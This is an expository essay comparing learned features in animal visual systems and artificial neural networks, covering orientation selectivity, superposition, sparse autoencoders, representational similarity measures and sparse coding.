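# When learned features recur across neural systems and when they diverge

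## What a feature is, and what it means for one to recur

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many simple units that pass signals to one another through connections of varying strength. In either, a researcher can record one unit while changing the input to find out what makes it respond. Often the trigger can be described in a few words, such as "an edge at this angle", and often other researchers find units that respond to the same thing in another animal or network. Cells that respond to edges at one angle occur in fruit flies, turtles, pigeons, mice and monkeys, and similar units form in artificial networks trained on photographs. Other properties differ between related species, or between two training runs of the same program. Comparative neuroscience studies these similarities and differences across animals, and interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries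 to work out what happens inside trained networks, studies them across models.

### Neurons and the visual cortex

A neuron signals with brief electrical impulses, and neuroscientists usually measure its response as the number of impulses per second. If they show an animal a bar at many angles and plot the average response against the angle, they get a tuning curve. For many cells in the visual cortex the curve has a single hump, which a formula like this one describes well:

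$$r(\theta) = r_0 + A\,e^{\kappa[\cos 2(\theta-\theta_0)-1]}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the angle at the top of the hump, $A$ is the hump's height, $\kappa$ sets how narrow the hump is, and $r_0$ is a baseline. The factor of 2 is there because a bar rotated by 180 degrees looks the same. A cell with a clear hump is orientation-selective, and its "preferred orientation" is $\theta_0$.

Each visual neuron responds to only a small part of the scene. That part, together with the pattern inside it that drives the cell, is the cell's receptive field. In the simplest cortical cells it works roughly like a stencil. Every point $i$ has a weight $w_i$, positive where light excites the cell and negative where light suppresses it, and the response to an image with brightness $x_i$ at each point is

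$$r = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i w_i x_i - b\Big)$$

where $b$ is a threshold. A stencil with one positive stripe between two negative ones gives a large total for a bright line along the stripe and very little for a line across it. The usual idealisation of such a stencil is the Gabor filter, a patch of parallel stripes that fades out towards its edges.

In mammals, visual signals travel from the retina through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay in the thalamus, to the primary visual cortex, or V1. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered orientation selectivity in V1 of the cat in the late 1950s, partly by accident, when changing a slide in their projector cast a faint line and the cell they were recording fired in response. They went on to distinguish simple cells, which need a stripe at the right angle and in the right place, from complex cells, which tolerate shifts in the stripe's position.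 V1 is a sheet of six layers. Layer 4 receives most of the input from the thalamus, layers 2 and 3 send signals mainly to other cortical areas, and layers 5 and 6 send much of their output to structures below the cortex. Layer 1, at the surface, holds few cell bodies.

Cats and mice both have orientation-selective cells in V1. In the cat, neighbouring cells prefer similar orientations, and the preference changes smoothly across the surface. All the orientations meet at points called pinwheels. In the mouse, according to the introduction to *Stimulus edges induce orientation tuning in superior colliculus*, cells with different preferences are intermingled at random, a layout called salt-and-pepper.

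### Units, directions and dictionaries

The stencil formula above also describes a common type of artificial unit. The unit multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds them up, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. A layer of $d$ such units produces $d$ numbers for each input, which form the activation vector $h$ in a $d$-dimensional space. A direction $\phi$ in that space is a fixed mixture of units, and the product $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the current input activates the mixture. A single unit is the special case of a mixture that contains only that unit.

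Mixtures matter because single units are often hard to interpret. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and found a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The team also found a clean car detector in one layer whose signal the next layer spread over several units that mainly detected dogs, and they named this superposition. A space with $d$ dimensions has only $d$ directions at right angles to each other but can fit vastly more that are nearly at right angles, and the overlap does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Superposition is still a hypothesis as a general explanation of polysemantic units. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that such units can arise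 even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

The standard tool for pulling overlapping directions apart is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. An encoder turns $h$ into a list of coefficients $z$, usually several times longer than $h$, a decoder $D$ turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$, and training minimises

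$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

averaged over many inputs. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second pushes most coefficients to zero, so that each input switches on only a few dictionary entries, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. Researchers then look at the inputs that switch on an entry and try to put a name to it. The result depends on the SAE's own random starting point as well as on the model, which is a nuisance for anyone comparing models: two dictionaries can differ even when the networks underneath do not.

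Researchers use the word "feature" in different ways. Olah and colleagues apply it to the direction itself, and Barez and colleagues add the condition that changing the activity must change the model's behaviour. Comparisons are easier if we separate what is detected from what detects it, so here a feature is a property of the input that a neuron or a direction responds to selectively. A neuron in a cat and a unit in InceptionV1 are different detectors, but both can respond to the same feature, such as a vertical edge.

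### Four things that can match

Saying that two systems share a feature can mean that their cells detect the same thing, that they compute it with the same circuit, that they compute it at the same stage, or that their detectors are laid out in space the same way. A match on one of these does not guarantee a match on the others.

Cats and mice clearly match on detection, at least if "responds to edges at a particular angle" is a specific enough description. It is harder to tell whether their circuits match. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a simple cell collects input from thalamic cells whose round receptive fields lie in a row, so that only a line along the row excites all of them. Vidyasagar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2015), in *Subcortical orientation biases explain orientation selectivity of visual cortical cells*, gave the thalamus a larger role. They silenced the cortex of anaesthetised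 cats with drugs, recorded from the incoming thalamic fibres, and argued that a slight orientation bias in those fibres could be the basis of the cortical tuning.

Pattadkal, Mato and colleagues (2018) built a model of mouse visual cortex in which random wiring is enough to produce orientation selectivity (*Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex*). Under this model, a cell's preferred orientation should shift as the stripes in the stimulus get finer or coarser, and they found evidence of such shifts in mouse neurons. If orientation selectivity comes from aligned inputs in cats and random inputs in mice, the two species produce the same feature with different circuits.

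More recently, researchers at the Technical University of Munich imaged individual synapses of mouse V1 neurons. López Lloreda (2026) reports in *‘Unbelievably beautiful’ evidence extends Nobel Prize-winning model of vision* that thalamic inputs responded broadly to orientation, while inputs from other cortical cells responded to specific angles. Meyer (2026), in the university's announcement, says this confirms Hubel and Wiesel's model. The result is good evidence that the mouse cortex sharpens orientation tuning. But broadly tuned thalamic inputs also seem compatible with random wiring, so the tuning of the synapses alone probably does not show which of the two circuits is present.

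Orientation selectivity can appear at several stages of visual processing, even within one animal. Mice have orientation-selective cells in the retina, the thalamus and the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct eye and head movements. Tang, Ardila Jimenez and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Receptive Field Properties of Neurons in the Mouse Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*, list orientation selectivity among the complex properties that researchers had recently found in the rodent thalamus. The review *Orientation-Selective Retinal Circuits in Vertebrates* treats the property as almost ubiquitous in vertebrate retinas but leaves open how much the retinal cells contribute to selectivity deeper in the brain. A mouse may well compute orientation more than once. In an artificial network, the corresponding question is which layer a detector appears in.

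Cats and mice differ in the layout of their visual cells, and Schmidt and Wolf's *Punctuated evolution of visual cortical circuits* treats pinwheels and salt-and-pepper as two distinct arrangements. Most artificial networks have no real counterpart to this layout. The order of units in a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two units along with all their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small stencils at every position in an image, do keep a map of the image, but the order of the stencils at each position is still arbitrary. Some researchers add a layout on purpose. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute at Stanford describes a 2024 project by Margalit and colleagues that used topographic networks to reproduce the brain's arrangement of visual cells, including pinwheels.

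### Inherited and independent matches

Biologists call a similarity between species homologous if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and convergent if it evolved separately in each lineage. The classification depends on how one describes the trait. Bat and bird wings are homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings, because their last common ancestor had forelimbs but could not fly. V1 in cats and mice is homologous, since both species inherited it from an early mammal. The orientation-selective cells of flies and mammals are more plausibly convergent, because the two groups' last common ancestor lived more than half a billion years ago and almost certainly had no visual cortex.

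In artificial networks, the closest thing to homology is descent from the same trained weights. If two teams each take the same released model and train it further, a feature that both new models share may come from the original. Convergence corresponds to networks that start from different random weights and learn the same features. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) draw this comparison with convergent evolution in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

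The comparison is loose in one respect, because two runs that differ only in their seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights, still share an architecture, which works rather like an inherited body plan. They normally share training data too. A match between two such runs is therefore weaker evidence of a general tendency than a match between networks with different architectures trained on different photographs.

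### The universality hypothesis

Universality is the hypothesis that different neural systems learn the same features when given similar inputs and tasks. Its best-known statement comes from the Circuits project, a series of articles that began at OpenAI in 2020. Olah and colleagues opened the series with three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic unit of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They did not present the third claim as new, since earlier researchers had called it convergent learning. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) traces it to both a 2015 paper by Li and colleagues and the Circuits work.

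In 2020, Olah and colleagues described the evidence that features recur across networks as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet). High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side of the receptive field and coarse pattern on the other, which often marks the boundary between an object and a blurred background. A few low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Earlier studies had found units in different networks whose activity was highly correlated, but Olah and colleagues considered this inconclusive, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector would also correlate. They wanted someone to characterise particular features thoroughly in many models, then check whether the same weights connect them.

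They also suggested a bolder test, in which researchers would first find a feature in artificial networks and biologists would then look for it in animals. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate for such a feature.

Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported something close to it in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). They showed mice 5,100 natural images while recording thousands of V1 neurons, then trained an artificial network overnight to predict each neuron's responses. They used the network to generate 20 images per neuron that differed from each other as much as possible while still driving the neuron strongly, and showed such images to the same mice the next day. Many neurons had a receptive field with two parts, one that responds only to a fixed pattern and one that responds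 to any crop of a certain texture. In about three quarters of the neurons, the texture part was tuned to finer detail.

The real neurons responded to the images at about 75% of the level that their single best image produced, and a different network architecture led to similar images. Both results suggest that the feature was not just an artifact of the artificial network that designed the images. Ding and colleagues say that the cells closely parallel the high-low frequency detectors. The parallel is in what the cells detect, and whether the mouse uses a similar circuit remains open.

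In an apparent counterexample, Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that small networks trained on identical data to do clock arithmetic, $(a+b) \bmod n$, had learned entirely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* disputes this, finding that the weighted sums inside these networks have equivalent geometry and topology. The disagreement is partly about how much detail to consider when deciding whether two circuits are the same. Barez and colleagues draw a related distinction between weak universality, in which networks converge on similar algorithms but may encode them differently, and strong universality, in which their internal representations converge too. They judge the weak version better supported.

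The hypothesis affects how much work interpretability requires. If features recur, careful study of a detector in one model makes it easier to understand in the next, and Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features". If they do not, each new model needs its own investigation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says that without universality, the effort to understand large language models would be practically doomed. Olah and colleagues thought the project could survive if researchers concentrated on a few important models and hoped that those did not change every year. Their view seems better, since an explanation of one widely used model is worth having even if it applies to no other.

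### Kirchner's three sources of variation

Jan Kirchner's short note *Neuroscience and Natural Abstractions* applies biological evidence to the hypothesis. Kirchner, who trained as a computational neuroscientist, posted it on the AI Alignment Forum. The title refers to a conjecture in alignment research that very different minds will form many of the same concepts from the same world. The note first describes orientation-selective cells, which are found in animals ranging from fruit flies through pigeons and turtles to macaques. It then lists traits that only some animals have: pinwheels in V1, the clustering of synapses by orientation, and the three-layered cortex of reptiles.

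Pinwheels and synaptic clustering are differences in layout, the latter within a single cell, and the number of cortical layers is a difference in the circuit. None of these is a difference in what the cells detect. This fits Kirchner's conclusion that broad principles are universal while the details of how and where the brain implements them vary. But almost any two brains share a principle if it is broad enough, so a testable version of the conclusion has to specify whether the feature, the circuit, the stage or the layout should match.

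Jan Kirchner attributes the variation to anatomical factors, genetic lineage and ecological factors. In artificial networks, the rough equivalents are architecture and number of units for anatomy, shared starting weights for lineage, and training data and task for ecology. The list omits chance, which is hard to isolate in animals. With an artificial network, a researcher can keep the architecture, data and task fixed, change only the random seed, and see which features recur.

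## Measuring whether two systems share a feature

It is hard to decide whether two networks that differ only in their seed have the same features, and the answer can depend on how one measures it. The usual approach is to show both systems the same $n$ inputs and record how strongly each unit responds. This produces two tables, $X$ for system A and $Y$ for system B, each with a row for every input and a column for every unit. Researchers normally subtract each column's average to remove differences in baseline activity.

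Methods for measuring whether two systems share a feature vary a lot. A recent review cited in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* documented well over 30 in use. Many of the popular ones build on one of four ideas, and a toy example with two units per system shows how much their results can differ.

### Four methods on one example

Suppose system A has one unit that responds to feature $a$, say vertical edges, and one that responds to feature $b$, say horizontal edges. Over the test images the two features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. System B also has two units, but each of them mixes both features:

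$$u = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

On a graph with one axis per unit, B's responses form the same cloud of points as A's, turned by 45 degrees and mirrored.

The most literal comparison is one-to-one matching. It pairs each unit in A with a different unit in B, choosing the pairs that make the average correlation as high as possible. The score ignores the order of the units and the overall strength of each unit's responses. It does not ignore mixing. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each feature, the correlation between $a$ and $v$ is

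$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,v)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_v} = \frac{\sigma^2/\sqrt{2}}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

and $b$ has the same correlation with $u$. No other pairing does better.

Strict pairing only works if both systems have the same number of units. Matching each unit in A to its most similar unit in B, with repeats allowed, removes this restriction but can overstate similarity, because a large network contains a decent match for almost any unit. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives an example of two small networks that have nothing in common but both match a larger third network perfectly. Under the paper's alternative, soft matching, a unit's weight can be split among several partners, but all units in a network have equal weight, and all of that weight must be matched. The third network then scores only 0.5 with each of the small ones.

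Linear regression is more forgiving. It predicts each unit in A from a weighted sum of all the units in B, and the score is the share of variance that the best weights $W$ explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\min_W \|X - YW\|_F^2}{\|X\|_F^2}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries in a table. In the example, $a = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $b = (u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, so $R^2 = 1$. Regression ignores any mixing or stretching of B's units that a linear map can undo. It also has a direction. If B contains everything in A and a great deal more, B predicts A perfectly while A predicts B badly.

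A different idea is to compare images instead of units. Each system finds some pairs of images similar and others different, and the table $XX^\top$ lists A's similarity for every pair. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, correlates A's table with B's. Machine-learning researchers mostly use a close relative called linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing networks:

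$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between every unit in A and every unit in B. It also equals the sum, over all pairs of images, of A's similarity times B's, so the formula compares similarity tables. RSA and CKA are formally equivalent once RSA includes a centring step, as The Transmitter points out. Rotating a cloud of points doesn't change the similarities between them, so the rotated pair has a CKA of exactly 1.

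CKA does react to stretching. Take a third system, C, with units $a$ and $3b$. Matching and regression both give it a perfect score against A, but its CKA is $10/(\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{82}) \approx 0.78$, because $b$ now dominates C's similarities. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this behaviour because networks trained from different seeds tend to agree on their largest directions of variation, and a measure that ignores stretching discards that agreement. They trained ten copies of an image network from different seeds and checked how often a layer's closest match in another copy was the layer at the same depth. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with CKA and 45.4% with regression. In Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, every measure they tried passed a similar test, so the gap probably depends on the type of network.

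The last method compares only nearest neighbours. For each image, it lists the $k$ most similar images in A and the $k$ most similar in B, then computes the fraction of images shared by the two lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all images. Rotation and overall scale don't affect the score, nor does any change in distances that leaves each image with the same neighbours.

| Method | Differences it ignores | A against B (rotated) | A against C ($b$ tripled) |
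|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Order and strength of units | 0.71 | 1 |
| Linear regression | Any mixing or stretching that a linear map can undo | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, overall scale | 1 | 0.78 |
| Neighbour overlap | Rotation, overall scale, distances beyond who is nearest | 1 | Usually below 1, depending on the images |

### Whether B has the feature

Whether B shares feature $a$ with A depends on whether directions count as detectors, or only units. No unit in B responds to vertical edges alone, but the mixture $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ responds to exactly what A's first unit responds to. If directions count, however, A also has detectors for $u$, for $v$ and for every other mixture of the two features, and shares all of them with B. We therefore need some reason to say that $a$ and $b$ are the real features and the mixtures are not.

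The inputs can provide one reason. If most images contain vertical or horizontal edges but seldom both, B's responses cluster along two diagonal lines, $a$ and $b$. A sparse autoencoder is designed to find this kind of structure.

Khosla and Williams took the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, many of which are clear edge detectors, and applied a random rotation to them. The rotation left hardly any trace of an edge detector, yet CKA scores the two sets as identical. They then compared pairs of trained image networks while gradually rotating the activity of one of them. The soft-matching score fell steadily, in early and late layers, whether the networks differed in seed, architecture or training images. If the choice of units were arbitrary, the rotation should have made no difference to the score. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological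 and artificial neural networks*, report that axes show the same kind of consistency between individual brains, and between brains and networks.

The likely cause is the nonlinearity, the step that sets negative totals to zero, because it acts on each unit separately. A passes on $\max(a,0)$ and $\max(b,0)$, while B passes on $\max(u,0)$ and $\max(v,0)$, and no weighted sum turns one pair into the other. So two systems that were equivalent up to a rotation before this step no longer are afterward.

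Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that if two networks match up to a linear map in two neighbouring layers, measured before the nonlinearity, then each unit in the earlier layer that is used for the task must match a single unit in the other network. The fraction of matched units is at least $m/d$, where $d$ is the number of units in the layer and $m$ is the smallest number of nonlinear units the layer needs for the task. This fraction approaches 1 for a hard task and a network with no spare units, and the choice between regression and matching then stops mattering. Most real networks have spare units, so the choice still matters in practice.

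### Similarity by chance

All these methods can give respectable scores to systems that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose we try to predict a unit's responses to 200 images from 100 units that output random noise. After subtracting the average, the responses are a point in a space of 199 dimensions, and the 100 noise units span 100 of them. On average, the part of the point that lies within that span has 100/199 of its squared length, so

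$$\mathbb{E}[R^2] = \frac{100}{199} \approx 0.50$$

The fit would be perfect with 199 noise units. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that once a system has at least as many independent units as there are inputs, any measure unaffected by invertible linear maps gives the same score whatever the units respond to.

In regression, researchers guard against overfitting by fitting the weights on some of the images and computing the score on the rest. Weights that fitted only noise don't predict the held-out data, so $R^2$ drops to zero or below. Penalising large weights, as ridge regression does, also helps.

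Chance also inflates CKA, and holding out images does not help because CKA has no weights to fit. Two unrelated sets of 100 noise units get a CKA of about 0.33 over 200 images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this baseline grows with the number of units relative to the number of images, which makes wide networks look more alike than narrow ones. The chance level for neighbour overlap with $k$ neighbours and $n$ images is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of width, which is just under 1% for 10 neighbours and 1,024 images.

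Their remedy is a permutation null, which works with any score:

1. Compute the score $s$ with the images correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that A's response to one image lines up with B's response to another, and compute the score again. Repeat this, say, 200 times.
3. Sort all 201 scores and take the one at the 95th percentile as the threshold $\tau$.
4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

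$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. The shuffles also give a p-value of $(1 + k)/201$, where $k$ is the number of shuffled scores at least as high as $s$.

Searching for matching layers can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best pair. For networks with 12 and 24 layers, that means choosing from 288 pairs, any of which could score high by chance. Researchers therefore need to run the same search on the shuffled data, applying one shuffle to all layers at once, and set the threshold from the best scores it produces. Gröger and colleagues found that correcting each pair of layers separately was not enough. Their corrections matter most for claims that larger networks are more alike, some of which were no longer supported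 after correction.

A shuffle only rules out chance. A fur detector and a dog detector, the pair the Circuits team worried about, would easily pass this test because photographs of dogs are full of fur. Telling them apart requires different images, such as hairless dogs and fur coats. The shuffle is also valid only if the images are interchangeable, which consecutive video frames, for example, are not.

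### Another animal as the yardstick

Correcting a score does not establish how high it must be to show that two systems share a feature. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes neuroscientists comparing brain activity in humans and other primates to establish homology, which is similarity inherited from a common ancestor. But a high score cannot show that a similarity was inherited, and the method may be so strict that it gives low scores even to systems that share a feature. It would be good to know the score between two mice before interpreting any score between a monkey and a mouse.

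Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. A model of the mouse brain should then predict a mouse's responses through the same class of mappings that connects two mice, and the mouse's responses should predict the model's in the same way.

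Candidate mappings were tested on three populations. The first was a set of AlexNets that differed only in their random seeds, with noise added to make the units more like neurons. The mappings were fitted on the networks' responses to 80% of 10,000 photographs and tested on the rest. The second was 31 mice, with electrode recordings from six brain areas while the animals saw each of 118 stimuli 50 times. The third was a group of people whose brain scans covered seven visual areas and 1,000 images.

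Soft matching gave the worst predictions in all three populations, and ordinary linear regression did clearly better. In the artificial networks, activity in two copies of the network was almost linearly related before the nonlinearity in every layer. The relation was noticeably less linear after the nonlinearity, then recovered at the next layer. So the team undid the nonlinearity, applied a linear map and reapplied the nonlinearity. This method beat linear regression and predicted about as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns, which suggests that little further improvement was possible. An approximate version also beat linear regression in the mice. It made no visible difference in the human scans, perhaps because each scanned point averages over many neurons.

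One might expect a strict method to be better at telling brain areas apart, even if it predicts less well. Thobani and colleagues checked this with a silhouette score,

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is now the average dissimilarity between recordings of the same area in different subjects, and $b$ the average dissimilarity between different areas. Soft matching did worse than regression here as well. It rated everything as dissimilar, including the same area in two animals.

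Mapping in both directions was important for judging models. The team compared networks with and without a brain-like spatial layout. When they used linear regression to predict human brain activity from the networks, the two kinds scored almost the same. When they predicted the networks from the brain, the scores differed clearly, and networks with a moderate pressure towards such a layout scored best. Predicting a model from the brain can reveal that the model has many features the brain lacks, even if it also has the brain's features. This direction is less reliable, however, because an experiment records only a small sample of neurons, so a model feature may look absent from the brain when the electrodes missed it.

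These results are compatible with the evidence that single units matter, because units in two individuals can line up better than chance and still line up too poorly for one-to-one predictions. But the results make it harder to apply the theorem of Yamins and Nayebi to real networks. Activity before the nonlinearity was close to linearly related throughout, but the units did not match well. Presumably the relation was not close enough to linear, or the networks had too many spare units.

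### Superposition can hide a match

Scores between single units can also be low because each unit carries several features at once. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) work out the simplest case in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*. If every unit in one network responds to a single feature and every unit in the other mixes $n$ features equally, the best correlation between units is $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.71 for two features per unit, as in the rotated pair, and 0.58 for three.

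To test this in trained networks, they generated data with 64 features, each present 10% of the time, and trained networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons to compress and reconstruct it. They trained two copies of each size from different seeds. Because they had made the data, they could identify which features each neuron carried. The two copies combined their shared features differently, and almost no neuron in one copy had a counterpart in the other whose mixture of features correlated with its own above 0.5.

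They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each copy and compared the dictionary entries instead of the neurons. The soft-matching score rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It fell for those with 8, probably because the two copies had kept few features in common.

The results on full-sized networks were more mixed. Longon and colleagues compared pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using 50,000 images. The autoencoders raised the matching score in a deep layer of both architectures and in a middle layer of the transformer, but lowered it in a middle layer of ResNet50. With regression, scores generally improved when dictionary entries from one network predicted neurons in the other, but got worse when they predicted the other network's dictionary entries. The researchers attribute the worse scores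 to reconstruction errors, which add up when both sides go through an autoencoder. Dictionary entries also predicted activity in the human visual cortex better than the original units did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer.

A control using dictionary entries from an untrained autoencoder indicates that the gains do not come merely from having more numbers. But nobody knows the true features of ResNet50, and the autoencoder may have built useful new combinations instead of recovering existing features.

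Regression and CKA also fail when there are more features than units. They worked on the rotated pair despite the mixing because two units are enough for two features. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) calculate that when two systems pack the same $n$ features into $m$ units in unrelated, random ways, both RSA and linear CKA come out near $m/(m+n)$. For 1,000 features and 100 units, that is about 0.09, even though the two systems represent exactly the same features.

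A system that compresses $n$ features into fewer units need not lose them. If only $k$ features are active at a time, a decoder can recover them from on the order of $k\ln(n/k)$ units, which is about 46 for ten active features out of a thousand. In simulations, two systems with identical features sometimes had lower CKA scores than two systems that shared only some features, because the identical pair was more tightly compressed. CKA is therefore unreliable for ranking pairs of networks by how many features they share.

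Liu and colleagues also looked for the effect in two pretrained vision models, DINO and CLIP, and found that dictionary entries usually predicted the other model better than raw activity did. This evidence is weaker than that from the simulations because the researchers trained the dictionaries jointly and rewarded each one for reconstructing the other model's activity, so we would expect some improvement even without superposition.

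Liu and colleagues' formula also depends on the two systems packing their features in unrelated ways, and they acknowledge that real systems may not. Complex cells in V1 and face-selective cells are very similar across individuals and species, which suggests that some prominent features reliably get their own neurons.

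## Input statistics: why edge detectors appear in so many systems

The simplest explanation for a recurring feature is that the systems receive similar input. In natural images, neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness because they usually lie on the same surface, and the boundary between two surfaces often appears as a line where brightness changes. A visual system with limited resources can describe these images more compactly if its detectors match such regularities. Neuroscientists call this idea efficient coding, and its best-known result is an explanation of the edge detectors in V1.

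### Sparse coding

Principal component analysis looks for regularities in a set of images by finding the patterns that account for the most variance, using only correlations between pairs of pixels. In natural images, these correlations depend mainly on how far apart the two pixels are and hardly at all on where they lie, so the components are waves that stretch across the whole image. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, ran the analysis on patches of 8 × 8 pixels and found patterns that were not localized, unlike the receptive fields of simple cells. They argued that many important forms of structure in images involve more than two pixels at a time. A straight edge is an example, since a whole row of pixels has to line up.

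In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, published the same year, they tried a different objective. They described each image patch $I$ as a sum of patterns $\phi_i$, each multiplied by a coefficient $a_i$, and minimised

$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over all pixels. In the second term, $S$ is a function, such as $|x|$ or $\log(1+x^2)$, that penalizes larger coefficients more. The parameter $\sigma$ sets the scale of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the error.

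The sparsity penalty is lower for codes that concentrate their activity in a few units. Suppose a patch contains a single edge. One code represents it with one unit at a coefficient of 1, and another uses four units at 0.5 each. Both have the same total squared activity, because $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, but with $S(x) = |x|$ and $\sigma = 1$, the penalty is 1 for the first code and 2 for the second. A pattern therefore lowers the penalty if it matches a structure that occurs as a whole in images.

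Training alternates between two steps. For each patch, the program holds the patterns fixed and searches for the coefficients that minimise $E$. It then adjusts each pattern slightly in proportion to $a_i(I-\hat I)$, averaged over many patches, where $\hat I$ is the reconstruction. This adds to each pattern some of the reconstruction error that remained when it was active. The sparse autoencoders used in interpretability also trade off error against sparsity, but their encoder computes the coefficients in one pass instead of searching for them for each input.

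Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes. Most of the patterns became small, oriented sets of stripes at a range of scales, much like the receptive fields of simple cells. $E$ contains no term for edges. When they trained the same program on artificial images made of isolated pixels or of gratings, it recovered the pixels or the gratings, so the edges must have come from the photographs.

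In a 1997 follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field examined codes with more units than the input has dimensions. The units' patterns then overlap, and several could account for the same part of an image. Sparsity selects the few that do so best, so a unit's response depends on the other units as well as on how well its own pattern matches the image.

The original model has a serious problem as a theory of how a brain learns, because its learning rule requires each synapse to have information about the receptive fields of many other neurons, some of them far away. Later models avoid this by using more local rules. The role of sparsity is also in doubt. As *Orientation-Selective Retinal Circuits in Vertebrates* points out, the first layers of networks trained to classify images also tend to become tuned to edge orientation, although their training rewards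 correct labels and does not explicitly require a sparse code. This makes the images look more important and the particular objective less so.

### Orientation selectivity across animals

If edges describe natural scenes well, orientation-selective cells should be common in animals with decent eyesight. They are, but the recordings come from very different parts of the visual system.

| Animal | Some places where researchers have recorded orientation selectivity |
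|---|---|
| Fruit fly | Optic lobe (T4 and T5 cells, which also detect motion) and central complex (ring neurons) |
| Zebrafish | Retina |
| Turtle | Retina |
| Pigeon | Retina |
| Rabbit | Retina, V1 |
| Mouse | Retina, thalamus, superior colliculus, V1 |
| Cat | Retina (mostly a slight bias), V1 |
| Macaque | Retina, V1 |

The pigeon was one of the first animals in which researchers found edge-detecting cells in the retina, soon after Hubel and Wiesel's work on the cat. One cell fired when a horizontal bar moved up or down through its receptive field, but did not respond to a vertical bar moving sideways or to a small moving spot.

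In the studies in the review, orientation-selective cells make up 14.5% of the retina's output neurons in the mouse, about 10% in zebrafish, and between 2% and 11% in the rabbit. In cats, 61% to 70% of output neurons have some orientation bias, but the bias is weak, so the higher figure does not mean that the cat's retina detects orientation better. Researchers have found cells that prefer horizontal or vertical orientations in every vertebrate retina where they have characterised orientation-selective output cells, but have found cells that prefer oblique orientations only in the mouse, cat, macaque and zebrafish. This pattern is consistent with natural scenes, which contain more horizontal and vertical contours than oblique ones, but the samples from some species are so small that researchers may have missed the oblique cells.

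Even within one retina, cells become selective for orientation in different ways. In the rabbit, some amacrine cells (a type of retinal interneuron) have branches that spread mostly along one axis. A bar along that axis covers more of the branches and excites the cell more, so the cell doesn't need inhibition to be selective. Other amacrine cells in the same retina have round branching fields and seem to become selective because inhibition reaches them unevenly.

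The survey supports efficient coding less strongly than the length of the table suggests, because the vertebrates in it are related. They may have inherited retinal orientation selectivity, or the cell types that make it easy to evolve, from a common ancestor. The fly is a better test because its visual system evolved largely separately, and artificial networks are better still because they have no ancestors.

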